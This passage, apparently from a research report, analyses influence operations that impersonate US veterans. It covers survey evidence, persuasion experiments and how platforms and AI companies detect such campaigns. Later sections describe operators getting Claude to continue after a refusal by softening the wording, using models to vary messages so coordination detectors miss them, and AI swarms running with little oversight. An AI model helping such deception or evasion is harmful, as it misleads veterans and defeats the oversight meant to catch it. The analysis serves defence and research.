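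The same problem affects the finding in AARP's *Under Fire* (2017) that veterans lost money to scams at twice the rate of other people, which was based on a survey of 710 veterans and 588 non-veterans. AARP (2025), whose survey included 570 veterans and active-duty troops, instead described veterans as about as susceptible to fraud as the general public. In that survey, 39 percent had heard from someone claiming to represent the Department of Veterans Affairs or another government agency, and 27 percent had lost money to fraud. Veterans may have become more cautious since 2017, but the change could as easily reflect different questions or samples.

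The most direct survey of this community on political falsehoods is one that Military Times (2024) ran with the University of Alabama and a group for veterans in journalism. Of the more than 2,400 veterans, service members, contractors and relatives who took part, 57 percent said someone had targeted them personally with disinformation, and another 23 percent weren't sure.

Readers can't reliably tell whether they have been targeted. Someone who spots a false post may wrongly assume it was aimed at him, and someone completely fooled by a fake comrade will not report it. Respondents named the news media as the main source of disinformation after malicious groups, so some of the 57 percent may have been thinking of ordinary journalism.

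About 92 percent of respondents were sure they could identify disinformation, but only around half thought that veterans in general could. When the organisers showed them posts from X and asked which were true, about 90 percent succeeded. But the ability to recognise a fake post evidently doesn't stop people from believing a false theory. Of the respondents, 27 percent mostly or completely agreed that a group in the United States was trying to replace native-born Americans with immigrants and people of color who shared its politics. About 9 percent agreed with the central claim of the QAnon conspiracy theory, that Satan-worshipping paedophiles secretly control the world.

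Readers of a military newsletter chose to take this survey. Ninety-two percent of respondents were white, 49 percent had a master's degree, and they had served for 19 years on average. Most veterans served for much less time, so the results are a poor guide to what a typical veteran believes and an even poorer guide to the beliefs of a 20-year-old private.

*Pentagon Concerned Russia Cultivating Sympathy Among U.S. Troops* (Seldin, 2019) reported that 46 percent of military households in a 2019 poll considered Russia an ally, compared with 28 percent of all Americans. *3-Star* (2020), a Military.com article, treated the 46 percent figure as an apparent result of Russian misinformation.

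The poll can't support that conclusion. It counted households, which include people who have never served, and the reported figures don't compare people who had seen Russian messages with people who hadn't. Differences in age or party between military households and others could produce the same gap. Opinions of Russia also change sharply with events. According to the Reagan Foundation (2022), which commissions the poll, the share of Americans who saw Russia as an enemy rose from 65 to 82 percent in the year that Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

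### Veterans' beliefs compared with the public's

Better evidence comes from surveys that try to represent all veterans. For RAND's *Prevalence of Veteran Support for Extremist Groups and Extremist Beliefs* (2023), Helmus, Brown and Ramchand surveyed nearly 1,000 veterans and compared their answers with earlier surveys of the public. Tomsich and Wintemute's *Militancy in the military* (2025) lists most of the figures below for the public, and Military Times' *Rand survey of veterans finds few espousing extremist views* (2023) gives the one for Antifa, a left-wing anti-fascist movement. The Proud Boys are a far-right group, and the Great Replacement is the theory about immigrants in the Military Times reader survey.

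| Support for or agreement with | Veterans | General public |
|---|---|---|
| White supremacists | 0.8% | 7% |
| Proud Boys | 4.2% | 9% |
| Antifa | 5.5% | 10% |
| QAnon | 13.5% | 17% |
| Political violence | 17.7% | 19% |
| Great Replacement | 28.8% | 34% |

Veterans' figures are lower in every row, but some of the gaps are small. With 1,000 respondents, a figure such as 28.8 percent has a margin of error of about three points, and Helmus and colleagues did not run significance tests. They concluded only that they found no evidence of greater support among veterans as a whole, which is a fair reading of the table.

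The large gap in the first row is probably misleading. The public's 7 percent comes from a Morning Consult poll of 2,000 people, 377 of whom had served or were serving. Of those 377, 4 percent supported white supremacist groups, five times the 0.8 percent in RAND's sample. Two surveys of nearly the same population should not differ that much, so part of the gap between 0.8 and 7 percent must come from how the pollsters asked the question and whom they reached. Within the Morning Consult poll, where everyone answered the same questions, support was 4 percent among people with military experience and 8 percent among those without.

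Differences in age and sex also make it hard to tell what military service itself contributes. Half of RAND's veterans were over 65, compared with a quarter of the Morning Consult sample, and 90 percent of the veterans were men. In the Morning Consult data, people under 35 were 3.7 times as likely as those over 65 to support white supremacist groups, and men were 3.3 times as likely as women. The veterans' age therefore lowers their figures, while their sex raises them. Some veterans also may not have reported views that they knew others would condemn.

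Tomsich and Wintemute put the same questions to 12,947 adults in 2022, including 2,255 with a military background, and adjusted for age, gender, race, income, education, region and party. They found no significant difference between people with and without a military background in agreement with QAnon or the idea that immigrants are replacing native-born white people. People with a military background were 4.1 percentage points more likely to approve strongly of the Oath Keepers, an anti-government group that recruits soldiers and police. They were also 5 points more likely to be very willing to use force on their own for a political goal, but 3.1 points less likely to think violence was justified "to keep our borders open". These differences are fairly small, and few given the number of questions.

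Not every survey agrees. Tomsich and Wintemute cite a survey by Robert Pape and colleagues that found veterans nearly twice as likely as non-veterans to endorse using force to return Donald Trump to the presidency. Pape's team excluded people aged 65 and over, which may help explain the disagreement. If so, younger veterans could differ from civilians their own age, but an average across all ages would obscure the difference because many veterans are older.

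This evidence includes almost no serving troops. RAND surveyed only veterans, and 62 of Tomsich and Wintemute's respondents were on active duty. With so few people, a result near 50% has a margin of error of more than 12 percentage points.

All of these surveys also measure what people believe, not how easily they could be persuaded. A veteran who has believed in the Great Replacement for ten years may be harder to persuade than a neighbour who has never thought about it. The results are still some evidence that veterans are not especially easy to persuade, since operators have addressed them online since at least 2011 and an unusually persuadable group might by now hold more false beliefs than the public. But this evidence is weak because nobody knows how many veterans those operators reached.

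A direct test would randomly assign veterans and civilians to a persuasive or neutral conversation, then compare the effect of persuasion in the two populations. The test would need a large sample because each effect is itself a difference between two groups. Suppose opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 15 points after adjusting for each person's first answer. An 80 percent chance of detecting an effect three points larger in veterans would require about (5.6 × 15 ÷ 3)² = 784 people in each of the four groups, or nearly 1,600 veterans.

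Recruiting a representative sample of that many veterans used to be difficult. The easiest list to use is the Department of Veterans Affairs' rolls, which leave out about half of all veterans, according to Military Times' *Research on veterans is broken. This tool aims to fix it* (2025). RAND and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, have since started a standing survey panel of about 3,000 veterans, chosen to represent all ages and regions. The panel is large enough for the experiment, but the experiment would need funding.

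### Whether a veteran's name persuades other people

Operators like those behind Uncle Spam and Harlan wrote as veterans for a general audience. Many civilians who see such accounts have little personal experience with veterans to check them against. More in Common (2022), a group that studies political division, found that 54 percent of Americans never or rarely talk with a veteran.

People may trust veterans without adopting their opinions. In *Leaders but Not Authorities?*, Caverley and Krupnikov (2024) showed 1,665 Americans a fictitious candidate in a congressional primary for their own party. They told a random subset that the candidate was a combat veteran. Some participants also read a statement in which the candidate cited national security to argue for a budget change their party would usually oppose. Democrats read a case for moving money from infrastructure to defense, and Republicans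 read the reverse.

People rated the veterans as stronger leaders, though the increase was statistically clear only for women candidates. On the budget, the statement raised support for the candidate's position by 8 percentage points when a non-veteran made it and by 3 points when a veteran did, and the 3-point effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Caverley and Krupnikov had predicted the opposite. The five-point difference between the two effects is about the same size as its standard error, so it could easily be chance and doesn't show that veterans are less persuasive. The result does show that people can see a candidate as a stronger leader without being more persuaded by that candidate on policy.

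A speaker's military rank may affect how persuasive they are. Drawing on nearly 12,000 survey interviews, Golby, Feaver and Dropp (2018) concluded in *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force* that senior officers can "nudge" public attitudes under certain conditions. But impersonating a real general is riskier than inventing a sergeant, because the Pentagon is likely to notice.

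Ordinary soldiers can also influence people by seeming to support or oppose a mission. *Do Soldiers Get a Say?*, by Krebs, Ralston and colleagues, reports an experiment in France, Israel, Britain and the United States. Participants read a news story and an interview with a soldier preparing for a possible deployment. The researchers varied the soldier's reason for enlisting, which affects whether readers think he supports the mission. In all four countries, support for the operation depended significantly on whether people believed the soldiers favoured it. Readers thought willing soldiers would fight better and felt uneasy about sending unwilling ones.

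This finding bears on the AI-generated videos of weeping soldiers that PolitiFact found during the Iran war. The soldier in such a video doesn't need expertise or an argument to persuade viewers. Some may turn against the war if they take him as evidence that the troops don't want to fight. Nobody has measured whether the videos had this effect.

Mentioning veterans can also affect trust in an institution. Espinoza's *Inspiring Confidence and Easing Insecurity in the Pre-election period* tested this in late summer 2024 by giving 1,287 Americans an article about recruiting election workers in Maricopa County, Arizona. One version described a drive to recruit veterans and their families, and the other did not mention them. The version that mentioned veterans raised confidence in the county's elections by 0.16 standard deviations but had no clear effect on confidence in elections where the reader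 lived. Confidence in Maricopa's elections rose by about 0.36 standard deviations among people who thought the 2020 presidential result illegitimate and by about 0.09 among everyone else.

An operator might try the reverse by inventing a veteran who claims to have seen fraud while working at a polling station. Espinoza's experiment doesn't show that this would work, since doubts may spread differently from reassurance. The comparison article also didn't name another group, so news about recruiting nurses might have reassured readers just as much.

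These experiments suggest that a false service record may help an operator look honest or show what "the troops" supposedly want, but there is little evidence that it makes an ordinary policy argument more convincing.

### How reach limits the average effect

Even if veterans were easier to persuade, an operator would still have to get their attention. Suppose an operator contacts 200,000 veterans, 2 percent of them (4,000) have a conversation, and their opinions move by an average of 10 points on a 100-point scale. If the people who ignored the message did not change, the average shift among everyone contacted is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 points.

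The same 4,000 conversations move the average across all 17.3 million American veterans by about 0.002 points. Contacting every veteran would bring the shift back to only 0.2 points, because 98 percent would still not talk. The next table varies the other two assumptions while keeping the number of people contacted at 200,000.

| Share who converse | Conversations | Average shift if each moves 5 points | If each moves 10 points | If each moves 20 points |
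|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 400 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 2% | 4,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 20,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

If veterans were 50 percent more persuadable than the example assumes, each conversation would move them 15 points and the average shift would rise from 0.2 to 0.3 points. An operator would get the same result by persuading 3 percent of people to talk instead of 2 percent. Plausible estimates of reach vary much more than that. Fewer than one in 1,000 of the voters whom Velez and colleagues invited enrolled in their chatbot service, while 12 percent of the veterans in AARP's 2025 survey said they accepted friend requests from strangers. These rates aren't directly comparable, because accepting a friend request doesn't mean having a conversation, but they differ by more than a factor of 100. For mass persuasion, uncertainty about reach therefore matters far more than any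 likely difference in persuadability between veterans and civilians.

### When one person is enough

An average can also hide the few people who matter most, such as those who commit extremist violence. About 15 percent of the people who committed extremist crimes in the United States between 1990 and August 2023 had a military background, according to START data that Tomsich and Wintemute cite. That is about double veterans' share of all adults, but close to their 14 percent share of white men, who make up most of these offenders. The share with a military background was higher, around one in four, among people involved in plots or attacks meant to kill or injure at least four victims.

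The Bush Center's *Protecting those who protect us* interprets the survey and crime data to mean that veterans are no more likely to hold extreme views, but those who do are more likely to act on them with deadly results. That fits the figures, but it doesn't mean veterans are easier to persuade. Extremist groups want people with weapons training and may simply choose them for the worst attacks.

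A foreign recruiter is also looking for rare people. Suppose that one veteran or service member in 100,000 has access to secret information and would give it to a stranger for money. A recruiter who contacts n people at random has a 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ chance of finding at least one such person, which is 18 percent for 20,000 people and 86 percent for 200,000. Even if two recruits went from complete loyalty to complete betrayal, a shift of 100 points each, the average among the 200,000 would move by only 0.001 points.

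A recruiter who chooses his targets needs far fewer messages. If he uses people's records and posts to find 200 who have both access and money troubles, and each has a 1 percent chance of agreeing, he has an 87 percent chance of recruiting at least one. The operator who approached people near Uyghur units in Syria used Claude for this kind of selection. Writing to 200 people instead of 200,000 also means a thousandth as many people who might become alarmed and report him.

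The average persuadability of veterans hardly affects this calculation, and a counterintelligence officer would learn almost nothing from an ordinary survey about how common willing recruits are. If one person in 100,000 were willing, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 1 percent chance of including even one, and that person would have strong reason to lie.

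## How platforms and AI companies detect and remove these operations

### Reports from users and veterans' groups

The oldest way to detect accounts that impersonate veterans is through complaints from real veterans. They may know things that platforms don't, such as whether anyone by that name served in the unit. But the platform still has to act on the complaint, and Facebook took 64 days to remove a page that impersonated Vietnam Veterans of America (VVA).

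The dates come from a 2018 letter to Congress by Vietnam Veterans of America (VVA), *Foreign Entities Imitating American Veterans Organizations and Sowing Discord*. VVA found the page on August 21, 2017, complained through Facebook's help tools, and contacted a member of the company's security team two days later. On September 26 the page broadcast a "live" video that was a 58-second clip about a vandalised monument, looped for about four hours. VVA reported the video too, but it had more than 37,000 views by October 3. On October 18 Facebook told a reporter that the page had not broken its rules. Six days later it removed the page for breach of copyright.

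Facebook said "Vietnam Vets of America" was not presenting itself as Vietnam Veterans of America (VVA), according to Stars and Stripes. Goldsmith told the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs that the page's managers quickly removed VVA's logo when VVA complained, which put them back within the rules. This made Facebook's position easier to argue. Facebook then said it was up to VVA to teach its members which page was real.

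Facebook seems to have removed the page because of publicity, after complaints had failed. Goldsmith recalled that it came down within 24 hours of members of Congress asking Facebook about it. The dates in VVA's letter don't fit that account, since the Senate hearing it describes took place a week after the removal, but reporters had been asking about the page for two weeks by then. Facebook also removed a fake Black Lives Matter page after a week of calls and emails from CNN, having first said that the page broke no rules, according to BuzzFeed News' *This Veteran Association Wants Facebook To Combat Fake Pages*. A small veterans' charity without press attention would probably have waited longer.

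VVA later found a contact on Facebook's threat intelligence team, who removed what VVA flagged but would not tell VVA anything about it, citing users' privacy. In the spring of 2018, VVA decided not to report the operator's new pages because it thought removing them would not stop others from appearing or reveal who was behind them.

Reports can also be malicious. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, who wrote about a campaign against the dissident Hui Bo. By this account, operators provoked Hui into arguments on X and then filed thousands of reports against his replies. X had restricted Hui's account by late November 2025, though OpenAI could not confirm that the reports were the cause. If Facebook had acted on every complaint immediately, it would have removed the impostor page in August, but an operator could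 have used the same quick response to silence a real veteran who exposed him.

### Signals from the account itself

A platform can see information about an account that other users can't, including the network address it connects from. In November 2025, X began publishing some of this information on each account's profile page, including the country or region where the account seems to operate and how often it has changed its name.

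In *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) used X's new location labels to study 8,200 politically engaged accounts that claimed to be in the United States. The labels placed half of them in the United States and half abroad. The accounts abroad were newer, had fewer followers and had changed their names more often. They were also 27 percentage points more likely to carry X's warning about a possible VPN, a service that makes a connection appear to come from somewhere else.

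Each of these signals is weak on its own. The gap in account age, for example, was 0.43 standard deviations. If ages follow a bell curve, someone who saw one account of each kind and guessed that the newer one was abroad would be right about 62 percent of the time. Post content was an even weaker guide. The accounts abroad posted more about scams and cryptocurrency, but they were no more partisan than the others and slightly less toxic, so a filter for angry political posts would have tended to miss them.

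Location is particularly hard to use as a signal in this community. American soldiers stationed in Germany and veterans retired in the Philippines post from abroad, and both may have good reasons to use a VPN. Goldsmith first assumed that the Bulgarian impostor page belonged to VVA members in Europe.

Account creation dates are more useful evidence when many accounts share them. Anthropic found that most of the 250 or more commenting accounts linked to a French agency's fake news sites were created in June and July 2025, when the agency was also registering the sites. Operators know about this signal, and some let new accounts behave normally for a while before using them. According to *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026), bots can now write natural language and build a social network, so follower counts and posting rates have become unreliable for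 detecting them.

### Why most flags can be wrong

When fake accounts are rare, even a good detector can flag more real users than fakes. Suppose that veterans' groups on a platform contain 100,000 accounts, of which 1 percent, or 1,000, are fake. A detector that catches 95 percent of the fakes and wrongly flags 2 percent of the real users would flag 950 fakes and 1,980 real users. About two in three of its flags would therefore fall on real people.

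The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common fakes are. In the next table, the detector and the number of accounts stay the same.

| Share of accounts that are fake | Fakes flagged | Real people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,998 | 5% |
| 1% | 950 | 1,980 | 32% |
| 10% | 9,500 | 1,800 | 84% |
| 50% | 47,500 | 1,000 | 98% |

If a platform closed every flagged account in the 1 percent case, it would lock nearly 2,000 people out of groups where some of them get help with benefits or talk to the only people who served with them. For nine in ten flags to be correct, the detector would have to leave 99.9 percent of real users unflagged.

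Detection is easier when it starts with a smaller group of suspects. If a veterans' organisation has reported some accounts and half of them are fake, the same detector is right 98 percent of the time. This is a good reason to take reports seriously without acting on them automatically.

A second check also helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Running an equally accurate, independent detector on the 2,930 flagged accounts would leave about 900 fakes and 40 real people flagged. But if both detectors treat new accounts abroad as suspicious, they would flag many of the same deployed soldiers, and the second would add little.

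### Accounts that act alike

Many investigations look at groups of accounts. Platforms use the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" when accounts work together while deceiving others about who they are.

*Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) explains the usual method for finding coordinated accounts. Analysts link each account to its actions, such as sharing a particular web address or hashtag. They then connect accounts that did the same thing, more strongly if it happened repeatedly, and use software to find tightly connected groups. Accounts run by one operator often avoid following each other, but this method can still link them by their actions.

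The method assumes that genuine users are at least somewhat unique in what they do online (*Beyond Disinformation*, 2026). If each of 10,000 unconnected people has a 1 in 10 chance of sharing any given article, the chance that two particular people both share it is 1 in 100, and the chance that they both share two given articles is 1 in 10,000. There are about 50 million possible pairs of people, so around 5,000 pairs would match on both articles by chance. For five articles, the expected number of matching pairs falls to 0.005, so even one would be suspicious.

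When a veterans' organisation asks its members to post about a benefits bill on the same morning, their posts will look a lot like a botnet's. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) makes the general point that not all coordination is manipulation. An analyst can find a coordinated group in the data but usually needs other evidence, such as shared hosting or false identities, to show that it is deceptive.

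Careless operators still leave patterns that expose them. Sites in the French agency's network once published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. The roughly 70 sites also shared one hosting arrangement, which let Anthropic trace them to a single operator. More careful operators now vary their timing and imitate the way a community talks, which makes them harder to find.

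### What a private conversation hides

One-to-one conversation removes the signal this method relies on. If 500 fake accounts share the same article, they create 124,750 pairs of accounts that did the same thing. There may be no matching pairs if each account instead talks privately with a different veteran and a language model tailors every message to its recipient. The wording varies with the veteran, the timing depends on when each one replies, and outside researchers can't see the conversations.

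The platform may still notice that many accounts connect from the same place, or that an account keeps writing to strangers who then block it. But it can't read the messages on an encrypted service such as WhatsApp. The veteran can report the conversation, but the operator is most successful with people who never become suspicious enough to report it.

Some operators reuse material even in private messages. The network that impersonated an Iranian activist, for example, reused its invented headline. A service that could read the messages might have spotted the repetition, but a language model could have quickly reworded the headline for each contact.

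### The argument about AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that AI will soon do the same thing to public campaigns. They define a swarm as a set of AI agents that keep their own identities and memories, work towards a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, run with little human oversight, and can operate on several platforms.

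One argument is that AI makes these operations harder to detect, because detectors look for accounts that are too similar to be independent. Older botnets were similar because their operators copied and pasted, which was the only cheap way to run thousands of accounts. A model can give each account its own voice, picture and daily schedule at little extra cost, so an operator can now run a campaign that is both large and varied. A veteran might then see 20 apparently unrelated people in his group adopt the same opinion and take this as a sign of what veterans think.

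According to *TeleTwin* (2026), bot detectors trained on older data lost accuracy when researchers on an earlier project, BotSim, tested them on a simulated botnet run by language models.

Varied wording may not hide AI agents if agents that pursue the same goal tend to act alike. *Optimal and heuristic strategies* cites research in which AI agents, without anyone directing them, produced coordination patterns similar to those of real information campaigns. However, the agents in that experiment were not necessarily told to avoid detection, and Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to train swarms to imitate genuine grassroots movements.

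A swarm also needs an audience. Schroeder and colleagues note that 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of what the Internet Research Agency posted on Twitter in 2016, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They suggest that AI can overcome the limits of such human-run operations, but better writing does not obviously bring a larger audience. OpenAI traced six posts on X to a single batch that a Russian-linked user had generated with ChatGPT. A post from an account with more than 600,000 followers got over 150,000 views, while one from an account with 827 followers got 57. Graphika's researchers found mostly "AI slop" in real operations, which is a reason to doubt that swarms this capable are already common. Social media companies and American intelligence also noticed the Iranian and Chinese campaigns of 2026 that ran on AI agents.

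This evidence covers only campaigns that somebody caught, so it would not include a swarm that worked as Schroeder and colleagues describe. Their argument is most convincing for small, closed groups, where a few dozen patiently run personas could dominate a discussion without needing a large audience. Getting attention still looks harder than avoiding detection for a campaign that aims to sway millions of people at once.

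Schroeder and colleagues mainly want to make attacks more expensive and easier to discover, and don't claim that any defence would be foolproof. They propose constant monitoring with public audits, simulated swarms for testing detectors, and optional "AI shields" that label posts likely to come from a swarm. As with the detector in the earlier example, most of the labels in an ordinary veterans' group would be on real members' posts unless the shields were extraordinarily accurate. Schroeder and colleagues recognise the danger of false accusations, and think manipulators could use them to discredit people.

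### Recognising AI-written text and images

Platforms and AI companies can also look for signs that a machine produced the content. People are bad at this with short posts. *When Detection Fails* (2025) asked participants to tell AI-written tweets from human ones. They were right 61.2 percent of the time when an ordinary language model wrote the AI tweets, and 53.9 percent when the model had been fine-tuned, or trained further, for the task. Humans wrote about 53.6 percent of the tweets, so answering "human" every time would have been right almost as often as participants were in the fine-tuned case.

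The participants expected AI to write formally, with correct grammar and too many emojis, so a persona that swears and misspells words would fool them. Detection software did better on tweets from ordinary models, which were completely detectable in some tests, but fine-tuning reduced one classifier's accuracy by nearly 30 percentage points. *TeleTwin* adds that text detectors have limited reliability on short posts in several languages, and that they cannot detect coordination because they assess one message at a time.

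Identifying AI text would do little to show which posts are deceptive. A real veteran may ask a chatbot to tidy up a post about his disability claim, and a person may write a deceptive post without AI. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported that much of what the Russian-run research centre in Latin America published was original work by its unwitting employees, which an AI-text detector would not have flagged.

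Detectors of AI images have a different weakness. Many standard tests use pictures straight from the generator, but *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) points out that pictures on social media have often been compressed and screenshotted. In *TextRich* (2026), which tested images from the generator GPT-Image-2, the best detector handled blurring well but did much worse after JPEG compression, which is routine online. *Déjà VAE* (2026) found that a widely used benchmark overstates how well detectors work on images in circulation, and warned that a false alarm can harm a real person. Platforms would need to know the false-alarm rate for degraded images, such as a genuine photograph from a soldier's funeral that people have saved and reposted for years.

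Provenance marks record where an image or text came from when someone creates it. One kind is a signed record attached to the file, but a screenshot won't include it. Another is a watermark, a hidden pattern in the image or text itself. The company that runs the model has to add the watermark, and people who run an open model on their own computers can leave it out. A missing mark therefore doesn't prove that the content was made without AI.

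An accurate mark can also fail to expose a scam, because romance scammers steal real photographs of soldiers and attach false names and stories to them.

### Country labels

Platforms can label where an account operates without determining how its content was made. Facebook's labels for large pages helped Goldsmith find foreign managers, but they were much less useful to ordinary readers. He told the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs that anyone could have clicked through to see that people abroad were running "Vets for Trump", but few if any followers did. Facebook automatically labeled only pages with more than 100,000 followers, so most impostor pages could grow for a long time without a label.

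The location labels X introduced in November 2025 covered individual accounts of any size. Axios' *X's new location feature exposes political accounts based outside the U.S* (2025) reported that some purported Trump supporters with thousands of followers seemed to be abroad, and suggested that X's payments to popular accounts might be one motive. Fortune (2025) found no evidence linking the newly exposed accounts to foreign governments.

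Some of X's first location labels were wrong, including one that placed the American author Hank Green in Japan. Social Media Today reported that Nikita Bier, X's head of product, blamed an older method of estimating location and promised that accuracy would soon be "nearly 99.99%". But even an accurate label would show a soldier in Kuwait as being abroad, and a foreign operator with a good enough VPN might still appear to be in the United States.

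Chuai and colleagues measured the labels' effect by comparing accounts that X placed abroad with accounts whose claimed location matched, from seven weeks before the labels appeared to fourteen weeks after. After adjusting for the change in posting among the matching accounts, they found that the accounts placed abroad posted 13.1 percent less than they otherwise would have. For example, if the matching accounts had gone from 100 posts to 90, the accounts placed abroad would have gone from 100 to about 78.

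The reduction was 29.2 percent for accounts in Africa and 24.4 percent for those in Asia, but it was too small to detect in Europe. One likely reason is that more of the accounts in Europe belonged to people who had moved there and had nothing to hide. Exposed accounts also sent 10.3 percent fewer replies to people in the United States, with no clear change in their replies to others.

However, the average number of reposts and replies per post barely changed (−1.2 percent, 95 percent confidence interval −6.7 to 4.6 percent). The labels appear on the profile page, not beside each post, so many readers probably never saw them. Facebook had the same problem with "Vets for Trump". This evidence suggests that country labels discourage some operators and help investigators, but do little to warn veterans reading the posts.

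When Chuai and colleagues checked, X had suspended 3.0 percent of the exposed accounts and 0.3 percent of the others. They could not see when the accounts were suspended, so they could not tell whether the labels had led to any of the suspensions.

### Advertising rules and Meta's changes

Advertising used to be an easy way to reach veterans. Facebook let the Internet Research Agency aim advertisements at people who followed organisations including AMVETS, Disabled American Veterans and the Wounded Warrior Project. In 2018 Facebook began requiring buyers of political advertisements in the United States to confirm their identity and location. In January 2022 its parent company, Meta, removed many targeting categories related to sensitive subjects such as politics, religion and health.

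These rules make the agency's method harder to repeat, though a nonpartisan veterans' charity may not count as a sensitive subject. They also cover only advertisements, which were the smallest part of the agency's work, and do not stop an operator who has bought a list of veterans from writing to them directly. Nobody seems to have measured whether veterans now see fewer deceptive advertisements. Foreign operators were still interested in advertising in 2026. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a Chinese operation whose internal report on Facebook recommended combining advertisements with ordinary posts.

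In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on notes that users write. It also said that its automated systems would concentrate on serious violations, such as terrorism and fraud, and that it would mostly wait for users to report lesser ones. The automated systems still target fake charities that ask for money, but probably not pages that republish old stories about benefit cuts to frighten disabled veterans. Removing such a page would therefore depend on the kind of complaint that VVA made without success in 2017.

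After the change, Meta kept its rules against networks of fake accounts, which concern who is posting rather than whether a post is true. Meta also continued to share some of its findings, including the tip that led OpenAI to ban the network that invented "Veterans for Justice".

### What AI companies can see

An AI company's records can reveal coordination that is hidden in private conversations. The Kenyan operator whom Anthropic banned asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 posts and told it to make them look spontaneous. Anthropic could see the instruction behind all of the posts, which readers on X saw as separate posts from separate accounts. Similarly, the people in Syria who received messages in their own dialect each saw one conversation, while Anthropic could see the operator's list of targets.

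OpenAI's February 2026 report also described users, probably in China, who drafted emails to US state officials and policy analysts under the name of a Hong Kong consulting firm. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) announced that OpenAI had banned Russian accounts promoting the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an "expert community" and is based in Israel. Recipients of the emails and readers of the institute's work would have had trouble discovering who was behind the emails or the promotion.

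The companies still depend on outsiders for some of their leads. Anthropic found seven of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report through its own detection and investigations. It found the Central African radio operation after a tip from an investigative group that tracks the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner, and the Kenyan operation after a tip from OpenAI.

After an investigation, Anthropic bans the accounts, adjusts its automated detection to look for the same behaviour, and shares indicators with other companies. Indicators are technical details, such as web addresses and account names, that let another company search its own records. For the French agency, they included an identifier that tied all of its sites to one account. Sharing matters because each company sees only part of an operation. Anthropic may have the instructions, while a social media company may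 have the posts and replies.

A model's refusal is a weaker defence. When Claude objected to a false dossier about a Malaysian politician, the operators negotiated milder wording and kept building. ChatGPT refused to help the Chinese law enforcement user plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

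### Operators who come back

Banned operators often return. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that a Russian operation it had already disrupted was using ChatGPT again, and its tip to Anthropic about Kenya also concerned a returning operator. When Anthropic banned 29 Claude accounts that one man in Bangladesh had rotated through, it said it expected him to try again. The Chinese operation that studied Facebook planned for backup accounts.

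Removal can still deprive an operator of most of his audience. The VVA impostor had 196,567 followers in October 2017, by its own count. By the following April, its two known successors on Facebook had 3,044 and 155 followers, together less than 2 percent of the original audience. The operator took only seven weeks to start posting on a new page but had not rebuilt his audience after more than five months. This may be the best available evidence that takedowns work against campaigns aimed at veterans, though it is only one case.

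The smaller pages were still a risk. VVA noticed that their followers were engaged and often answered questions about which unit they had served in and when they had deployed. Those answers would be useful for writing personalized messages, even to such a small audience.

Removing accounts quickly also matters. According to the Chinese user's report, platforms removed almost 200 of the accounts in the campaign against Takaichi within the first few days. OpenAI found that none of the campaign's surviving YouTube videos had more than four views. The campaign might have failed anyway, since few of the same unit's posts on other subjects had attracted much attention. But early removal gave the accounts no time to build an audience like the one the VVA impostor gained while Facebook considered the complaints.

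Bans and shared indicators do not affect operators who run an open model on their own computers. The Chinese user's reports described teams that had experimented with two such models, DeepSeek and Qwen. Not every operator does this, and OpenAI noted the irony that Chinese operators had used an American model to criticise American AI. When operators do run their own model, only the platform is left to notice their accounts. If they write privately to one sailor at a time, perhaps only the sailor is in a position to notice them.

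## What governments, armed forces and veterans' groups have tried

Most American measures since 2019 have taught potential targets, such as sailors, how to recognize a false friend. This makes sense, since the target may be the only person in a position to notice one. Other measures limit what strangers can buy or learn about soldiers, and until 2025 several federal offices also watched for foreign campaigns. Hardly anyone has tested whether these measures protect veterans or troops.

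### What Congress recommended

Goldsmith wanted the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) to take responsibility for the problem. According to U.S. Medicine's *Targeting of Veterans*, he told the House hearing in November 2019 that online safety was part of veterans' health, and asked for a deputy assistant secretary for "cyber-health" whom Congress could hold to account. VVA followed up with a letter to the White House in December. An opinion article in The Hill later said nobody had answered the letter.

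The committee made seven recommendations in its own December 2020 report, the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 116-657*. The Republican members backed two of them.

| Recommendation | Republican members | Nearest thing in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Public awareness campaign | For | Posters from VVA and a federal agency, videos from a charity |
| Online safety training by VA and the Pentagon | Against | A legal requirement for the Pentagon only |
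| Partnerships between platforms and veterans' groups | For | Facebook and Twitter verified veterans' groups' accounts |
| Closer checks on accounts with large followings | Against | Facebook already had some |
| Changes to privacy law so platforms can tell police more | Against | Apparently none |
| More sharing of data on fake accounts | Against | Voluntary sharing |
| Identity and location checks for all accounts | Against | X's country labels |

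The Republicans didn't dispute that foreigners and criminals were targeting veterans, but they argued that a veterans' committee shouldn't rewrite the rules for social media and that new rules might silence conservatives. They also doubted that VA had the expertise to design training when the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security already had some. The committee approved the report by voice vote, and Republicans neither objected nor offered support, according to Roll Call's *After Capitol riot, a call to protect veterans from disinformation* (2021).

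The FBI officials who briefed the committee were also wary of legally requiring platforms to report fake accounts, because they feared that platforms would share only what the law required and stop the informal exchanges that the FBI found useful. They did want to hear about suspicious accounts before platforms removed them. The proposed change to privacy law was narrower than a reporting requirement. The committee had found that a platform could sometimes volunteer the content of a suspicious message to the police, but not records identifying whoever had opened the account.

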